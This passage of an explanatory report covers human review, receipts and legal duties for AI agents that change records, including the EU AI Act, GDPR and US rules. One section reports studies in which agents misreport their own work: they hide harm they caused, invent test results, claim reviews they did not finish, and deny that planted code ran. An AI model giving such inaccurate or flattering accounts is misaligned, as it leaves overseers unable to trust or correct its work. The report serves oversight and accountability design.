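| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
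| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, and the benefit of arranging them around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version, perhaps because a single sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

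The volunteers also saw far more unsafe actions than an employee would. Someone who sees one unsafe action in a thousand is less likely to be looking for it. The screen also depends on the tracking program, which identified 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts a summary that looks complete but isn't could do worse than one who has to read the log.

### The change receipt

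If the employee leaves out the 35 accounts and approves the rest, the receipt might read:

> The service assistant deleted 1,205 customer accounts on 6 May 2026 at 10:21.
>
> Employee 14 requested and approved this under rule 19.
>
> It left out 35 accounts that held store credit or had an open order.
>
> A check at 10:23 found all 1,205 accounts marked as deleted. The payment company has confirmed that it erased saved cards for 612 customers. It has not yet replied about 7 others.
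>
> To undo: open "Deleted accounts" and restore one account or all of them, until 5 June 2026. Customers will have to enter their cards again.
>
> Reference: CHG-48391

The receipt shows what the harness found after the deletion, which may differ from the preview. It includes the seven missing replies because a plain "success" would leave them out. It also gives a date and a place to go, since "this action is reversible" is of little use to an employee who doesn't know how to reverse it.

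Software can fill in every line of this receipt from the audit log. There is now quite a lot of evidence that assistants' summaries of their own work are unreliable, although they would be easier to produce and might read better.

### What agents report about their own work

Zhong and colleagues recorded how agents reacted after causing harm, where the report made the reaction clear. In 68% of those cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and then reported that no problems had occurred. In 21%, the agent acknowledged the harm and apologised. In 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps.

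Those reports were self-selected, but ordinary sessions have problems too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Most of the claims they studied that agents had retracted after a user objected overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent reported a new version of a program as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. Sorting out a disputed claim took a further 4.3 messages from the user on average, and a median of about 6 minutes of the agent's time.

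Agents also leave a great deal out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs and found that the average message referred to about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable, because the typical session had 59 actions and users don't want to read a sentence about each one. But when an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the work, which is more worrying for a receipt. If the retailer's assistant planned to leave out the 35 accounts but deleted them anyway, its summary might well state that it had left them out.

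Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but they used a model to match claims to actions, and its results often differed from a person's judgement, so they draw no conclusion from that figure. Their study uses the same public collection of developer sessions as the study by Yang and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested a different kind of claim, that an agent has checked everything. Agents running 12 recent models were asked to review sets of files and report how much they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed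 a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The retailer's preview should therefore state that 4 accounts have open orders only if the log shows that the agent searched all 1,240 accounts.

Even an agent that discloses a problem may get the facts wrong. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file took the place of a program component that the agent meant to run. The agent mentioned the security problem in thirteen final reports, but in three of these it denied that the planted code had run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials.

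Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they asked the same model to look for them, and about 9% of its alarms were false. A detector like this could check the assistant's chat messages to customers. For the receipt, copying the facts from the log is simpler and avoids the errors a detector would miss.

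### Why a confession doesn't establish the cause

A log can show that the assistant deleted an account, but people usually also want to know why. If they ask the model, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, it generates a new answer from the conversation so far, including the accusation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such answers to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give sincere but false reasons for what they did. It adds that healthy people also invent plausible reasons for their choices, so an employee's explanation deserves some caution too.

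In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged the age of a text's author, learned the truth, and then explained their reasoning. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up, but the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most influenced by it. A candid, self-critical explanation therefore doesn't show that the model has identified what went wrong or that it will do better next time. The study covered only one kind of judgement, which is very different from deleting records, but it's hard to see why models' explanations of database errors would be more reliable.

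A stricter test changes one feature of a situation, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) used this method on four models. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned the framing. This shows that an explanation can omit something that changed the decision. The paper cautions that the results don't mean models are especially blind to framing, because a changed number is easier to name than a change in the prose.

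Reasoning that a model writes before acting is better evidence than a confession. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted text favouring a model's second choice into its reasoning. The model always switched to that choice when its preference for its first choice was still weak, and it switched 62.5% of the time when that preference was strongest. The written reasoning evidently influences the action, so the retailer should keep it in the log, though it may be incomplete. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took an answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint. It also reviews work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task.

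Explanations may improve as models get larger. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying which changes to the evidence would alter their own decisions. It also found that some prompts made explanations look more convincing without making them more accurate, which is a risk for any company that asks its assistant for a reassuring tone.

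The retailer should therefore use the log as the source of facts for its previews, receipts and dispute accounts. If it includes the model's reasons, it should label them as the model's own account and say whether the model wrote them before or after the action.

### When someone disputes the change

Suppose a customer phones on 20 May to place an order, and the employee can't find her account. The receipt shows that the assistant deleted it two weeks earlier, but she wants to know why it picked hers. The account of the dispute might read:

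> On 6 May, an employee asked our assistant to delete accounts that nobody uses. The assistant selected accounts with no online sign-in for three years. You last signed in on 11 February 2022, but you have placed three orders by phone since then, which the search did not count. Before approving the deletion, the employee saw the number of accounts and the sign-in rule, but not your phone orders. We have restored your account and your order history, but we can't restore your saved card. If you disagree with anything here, a manager will review it. On 20 May, after your call, the assistant gave this explanation: "I treated sign-ins as the best measure of whether an account was in use." We can't confirm that this was the reason.

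The first two paragraphs explain the deletion without the model's help. They also show that the same mistake probably affected other customers, so staff should search the other 1,204 deleted accounts for phone orders before 5 June. The model's explanation adds little. A log entry showing that the assistant had read an old staff guide that defined "active" as "signed in" would be more useful, because the retailer could correct the guide.

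It can also test that lead by giving the assistant the same request on a copy of the database, several times with the old guide and several times without, because a model's output can vary. If the assistant counts phone orders only when the guide is absent, the guide probably caused the mistake. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

Surapani and colleagues treat users and the people whose data an agent handles as the source of the agent's legitimate authority, and argue that both should be able to contest an action afterwards. An account like this one makes that possible only if someone who can reverse the decision reads the complaint. The retailer also has to leave other customers' details out of the account, and in a fraud case it may have to withhold some of the checks it used.

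### People who never used the assistant

The customer who phoned had never used the assistant. The employee saw the preview and the receipt, but the 1,205 people who lost their accounts saw neither, although they knew things that the retailer's search had missed. The retailer could email all 1,240 account holders two weeks before the deletion, with a link that keeps the account open. That would cost very little and reach the people most likely to notice a mistake.

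A notice after the change should tell each customer what changed in their record, when it changed, and how to object. The time limit for objecting should start from the notice. Otherwise, a customer notified on day 28 of a 30-day period would have only two days to act. When the assistant changes an email address, the retailer should write to both the old and new addresses, because if a fraudster requested the change, a notice sent only to the new address would not reach the customer.

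Some affected people are harder to reach. If a customer has saved her sister's home as a delivery address, the retailer may only be able to contact the sister by post. Disclosures are also easy to mishandle. If the assistant emails one customer's order history to another, staff will naturally ask the recipient to delete it, but they also have to tell the customer whose history it was, because she has no other way of finding out.

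### Too much to read

Giving people more text may lead them to read less of it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information, but 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions. These answers are compatible because people can want a record to consult when something goes wrong without wanting to read it every day.

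Fuller prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, an employee would need about 55 minutes to answer 100 consequence-based prompts, compared with 27 minutes for 100 short ones. Their volunteers answered only 12 each, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through 100 prompts. But volunteers took about 5 seconds less per decision when the same facts were arranged around the consequence than when they were presented as a log, so length isn't the only thing that affects decision time.

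The retailer can show more text when more is at stake. Looking up an order needs no notice. After an address edit, one line is enough: "Your delivery address is now 12 Mill Lane, Leeds. Not right? Change it back." The full preview is for actions like the bulk deletion, and even there the list of 1,240 accounts can sit behind a link. A hurried employee will miss whatever isn't on the first screen, so the retailer should set fixed rules for what appears there instead of leaving the choice to the assistant. The first screen should always show anything that can't be undone, exceptions such as the 35 accounts, and any effect on people other than the user.

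## What do laws and standards require?

Most of the logs, undo periods, prompts and receipts described so far are optional for the retailer. The law requires some of them, but rarely because an AI system has write access. The EU's AI Act bases its strictest duties on what people use a system for. Those duties therefore cover a read-only system that scores loan applicants, but usually not an assistant that pays refunds and deletes accounts. Some older American rules apply to the operation itself, such as changing a record, whether a person or a program does it.

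Suppose the retailer is British and also sells to customers in Ireland and Arizona. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can both apply to a company outside the EU that serves people inside it.

| Rule | Does write access trigger it? | Log | Reversal | Confirmation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No, the use does | Yes | A person must be able to override or reverse an output | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes, for some decisions |
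| US drug and food records, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes | Yes | Earlier entries must stay readable | No | No |
| US health data, HIPAA audit controls | No, reading counts too | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | A transaction does | No | A customer may cancel some mistakes | No, but a prompt can remove the right to cancel | No |
| GDPR | Partly | Some records | Ability to restore data after an incident | No, but a right to human review of some decisions | Yes, for some decisions |

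### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which include recommendations and decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). This definition covers both a system that recommends a refund and one that pays it. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

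The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, whoever develops it and supplies it under their own name) to make it able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. The wording is general and doesn't mention tool calls or before-images. The records must also help identify a "substantial modification", but the Act uses that term for an unplanned change to the AI system itself, not to the data it handles, such as an edited address.

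Article 12 sets out specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm such a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not apply these logging and confirmation requirements to credit decisions.

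Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a supplier hosts the retailer's assistant, most of the logs may be under the supplier's control, so the retailer needs a contract that gives it access. Six months may be too short. If a lender kept its logs only for the minimum period, a customer who found out in the eighth month that it had refused her because of a wrong record would have no log to rely on.

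Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that explain what the system can do, how accurate it is, which circumstances could make it risky, how people can oversee it, and how to collect and interpret its logs. These instructions are for the organisation, so they don't replace a receipt for the customer. Under Article 26, a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system.

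### Overriding and reversing an output

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, ignore, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

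An employee can easily override a read-only AI credit adviser by making a different decision, but a system with write access may already have acted. Suppose it refuses an instalment plan, cancels the order that depended on it and emails the customer. An employee can reverse the refusal, but the last item in stock may have gone to somebody else. Article 14 of the EU AI Act plainly covers the refusal. It is less clear whether "output" includes the cancelled order and the email, and the Act has no general duty to compensate for effects outside the system. A provider that takes Article 14 seriously would let an employee review a refusal before the system cancels the order.

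The article also doesn't require a person to approve each action. A company could comply with periodic monitoring and a stop button where that is proportionate. The article doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes either, although Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands. An overseer who has the authority to reject decisions but rarely notices bad ones might satisfy the design requirement while adding little protection. The provider would still have to show that the oversight was effective, so evidence of how reviewers perform ought to matter.

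### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision based on the output of most kinds of system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

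A person refused a loan could have a right to an explanation under Article 86. The customer from the last section whose account the assistant wrongly deleted probably wouldn't, however badly the deletion affected her, because ordinary customer service isn't an Annex III use. The right also depends on a decision being made, so a lender has to explain a score that an employee relied on even if the system changed no record. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

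The article lets the lender choose its sources, but the log and the lender's own rules are safer than the model's account of its reasons.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Many web pages still give the old date. Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law. The amendment did not change the wording of those articles.

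It postponed only part of the Act. The general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, isn't among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended article on dates. On paper, that right therefore already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain yet. Until a court or regulator settles this, someone refused credit has a firmer basis for requesting an explanation under the GDPR.

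The Act also exempts high-risk systems first put into service before the relevant date, until their design changes significantly. A credit adviser launched in November 2027, just before the deadline, could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Adding write access may count as a significant design change, which triggers full compliance according to the preamble to the EU regulation. The preamble doesn't specify whether a new tool or permission counts. Giving a read-only credit adviser the power to lower customers' limits would change what it can do to people, so that change seems clearly significant. Whether replacing the underlying model counts is less clear, and that question will come up far more often.

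### Logging standards

The European Union said that late technical standards were one of its main reasons for the delay. Article 12 doesn't specify which fields to log, and standards are supposed to fill in such details. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal.

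Two documents deal directly with logging. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that also covers transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks it as a draft, so the text a supplier claims to comply with may still change. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, covers logging by AI systems. An international standard can be good engineering advice, but it doesn't create the European presumption of conformity unless Europe adopts it and the Official Journal lists it. The same is true of Sharif's proposed log format, although it requires more than Article 12 does for payments.

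The dates are now fixed, so late standards won't postpone the duties again unless legislators change the Act. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to show that its log is adequate. A retailer preparing a credit assistant could reasonably start with the before-and-after log entry described earlier, because it would cover most of what an authority might ask about a change.

### American rules for changing records

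Some companies have to keep records for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as a drug maker's manufacturing records. *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out how companies must protect these records if they keep them electronically. Paragraph (e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record. A change must not obscure the information previously recorded. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it.

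If an agent corrects the temperature in a manufacturing record from 24.1 °C to 21.4 °C, the company must keep 24.1 readable, so the law in effect requires a before-image. An agent that only looks up the temperature triggers no entry under this paragraph. The rule doesn't require an undo button, a confirmation prompt or an explanation of why the agent made the change, but the company must separately check that whoever alters a record is authorized to do so.

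The rule refers to "operator entries and actions", wording that predates AI agents. It would be risky for a company to argue that an agent isn't an operator, because the rule is meant to make changes to the record traceable, and somebody decided to let the agent make them. The audit trail also has to record changes "independently", which is hard to reconcile with a log written by the agent.

The paragraph covers only records within the FDA's requirements. It applies to closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records control access, and a neighbouring rule extends similar controls to open systems. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, the FDA acknowledged complaints that some readings of the rules, including those on audit trails, raised costs without much benefit to public health. The agency kept the audit-trail requirement but chose to enforce it with discretion.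 Other FDA rules may still require a company to document changes.

American health data rules cover reading as well as writing. Under the eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, part of the rules made under the health privacy law HIPAA, health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors must "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health information. Looking up a patient's test result is activity, so a read-only assistant needs a log as much as one that can edit the result. Somebody also has to examine the records.

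The audit rule doesn't list the fields to log. The US health department's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (HHS, 2017) describes audit trails as records of what applications and users do within a system, which leaves an organisation plenty of choice. Write access brings in a separate requirement, in the same section as the audit rule, to protect health information from improper alteration or destruction. That section also allows only people or "software programs" with access rights to reach the information, so a hospital can give an agent its own rights instead of letting it use a nurse's.

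### Mistakes made with an electronic agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that each US state can choose to adopt. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under the Act, a program that acts without a person's review is an "electronic agent" and can form a binding contract for whoever uses it. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effects of some mistakes.

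The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* lets customers avoid the effect of some mistakes they make when ordering through an automated system. Suppose a customer wants one coffee machine, types "11" by accident, and the retailer's assistant orders 11 without showing her the quantity. She can avoid the effect of the mistake if the assistant gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the retailer that she didn't intend the order, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The retailer can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

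If the assistant had shown "11 coffee machines, $660" and asked her to confirm, she would lose this right even if she had clicked without reading, though other law might still help her. Section 10 therefore gives the retailer a reason to add a confirmation prompt, although it doesn't require one. The official comment to the model law uses a confirmation screen as an example of an opportunity to prevent an error.

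If the customer types "1" and the assistant orders 11, the mistake is the assistant's, so she can't count on the special right in Section 10, which covers only errors "made by the individual". The official comment treats an electronic agent's mistake as a system error, to which the contract and the general law of mistake usually apply. The customer may well have a good claim under the law of mistake, since the retailer's own system caused the problem. Two guides describe the Section 10 rule more broadly than the statute supports. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies it to purchases by AI shopping agents and adds that it holds "even if the user made the error", which suggests that it also covers the agent's errors. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also introduces it as an answer to mistakes by the agent.

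The rule also requires the customer to be dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", so Section 10 doesn't obviously help if her own shopping agent misunderstands her and orders 11 machines. It also doesn't help once she has received a benefit she can't give back. Someone who buys a confidential report by mistake can return the file, but according to the official comment, having had access to the information already counts as a benefit.

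### Keeping logs and erasing personal data

The GDPR limits how much the retailer can log. The retailer may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. People can ask it to erase their data in some circumstances. The AI Act doesn't override these duties. The European Union restated in the 2026 amendment that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific provisions on matters such as detecting bias.

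The right to erasure has exceptions, including where a law requires the organisation to keep the data or where it needs the data for a legal claim. A lender can therefore rely on the AI Act's six-month minimum to keep the logs the Act requires, but not to copy every customer's full chat history into them. The retailer's ordinary assistant isn't high-risk, so the retailer has to justify each field by its own needs. It can easily defend keeping an old address for 30 days so that staff can undo an edit, but would struggle to defend keeping it for five years in case it turns out to be useful.

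Rollback can also undo an erasure. Suppose the retailer erases a customer's data at her request on 20 May, and on 21 May an agent damages the database. If the retailer restores the backup from 19 May, her account comes back. The retailer should keep a short list of erased account numbers outside the backup and delete those accounts again after every restore.

Soft deletion raises a similar problem, because it hides a record without erasing it. The 30-day undo period suits an employee clearing out old accounts. But when a customer exercises her right to erasure, the retailer has to act without undue delay, and normally has to tell her within a month what it has done. The assistant therefore needs to distinguish "close my account" from "erase my data", and the retailer may need a shorter undo period for erasure requests.

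The GDPR also gives the retailer reasons to keep some of the records and backups that write access requires. An organisation must take security measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident. If a security failure causes the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, the organisation must document it. It usually has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the incident is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A read-only assistant can trigger these duties by leaking an order history. An assistant with write access might also trigger them by destroying 1,240 accounts or altering 200 addresses, depending on whether a security failure was involved.

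### Guidance and obligation

Governments also publish advice on agents, and some of it fits write access better than the statutes do. Singapore's framework, for example, lists reasons to require human approval. But it is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. The same is true of joint recommendations from several countries' cybersecurity agencies and of advice from the US standards institute, NIST, whose frameworks are generally voluntary for private companies.

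How much weight advice deserves depends partly on who wrote it. A data protection authority such as Spain's can fine companies under the GDPR, so its guidance on AI agents is useful evidence of how it would judge a complaint, though a court could disagree. Advice can also become binding through a contract, for instance if the retailer's agreement with a bank requires the retailer to follow a NIST framework.

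The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act fall into the same category. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the Act's transparency duties. The Omnibus itself mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems before sale. The codes help show which technologies a body is qualified to assess, but they create no duty to log or reverse an agent's actions.

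### The retailer's assistant, and the same assistant for credit

The AI Act requires little of the customer-service assistant when it serves Irish customers. Since 2 August 2026, the provider has had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty is the same whether the assistant only answers questions or also pays refunds. The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Neither duty requires a log of refunds, a way to reverse them or a prompt before an account is deleted. The retailer's main legal reasons for having these safeguards come from the GDPR and, in Arizona, from the law on mistaken orders.

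Now suppose the retailer uses the assistant to decide who may pay in instalments. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, as credit assessments ordinarily do.

| | Read-only | With write access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | AI disclosure; GDPR for the data it reads | The same, plus GDPR duties if a security failure alters or destroys data |
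| Credit decisions | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027; GDPR rules on automated decisions | The same, but reversing an output may mean undoing changes it has already made |

Making the credit assistant read-only wouldn't take it out of the high-risk category, and it wouldn't necessarily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Those rules apply when a decision with legal or similarly serious effects involves no meaningful human judgement. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Where the GDPR allows these decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the result and ask for a human to review it. Having an employee approve every score without reading it would therefore be a weak legal defence, and it would do little to protect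 applicants.

If the retailer bought a general customer-service assistant and turned it into a credit assessor, it would also normally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties in Articles 12, 13 and 14. It would need technical documents and test access from the original supplier. The amended Act generally requires the supplier to provide these, unless the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that overlooks such a clause could be legally responsible for a log and an override that only its supplier knows how to build.
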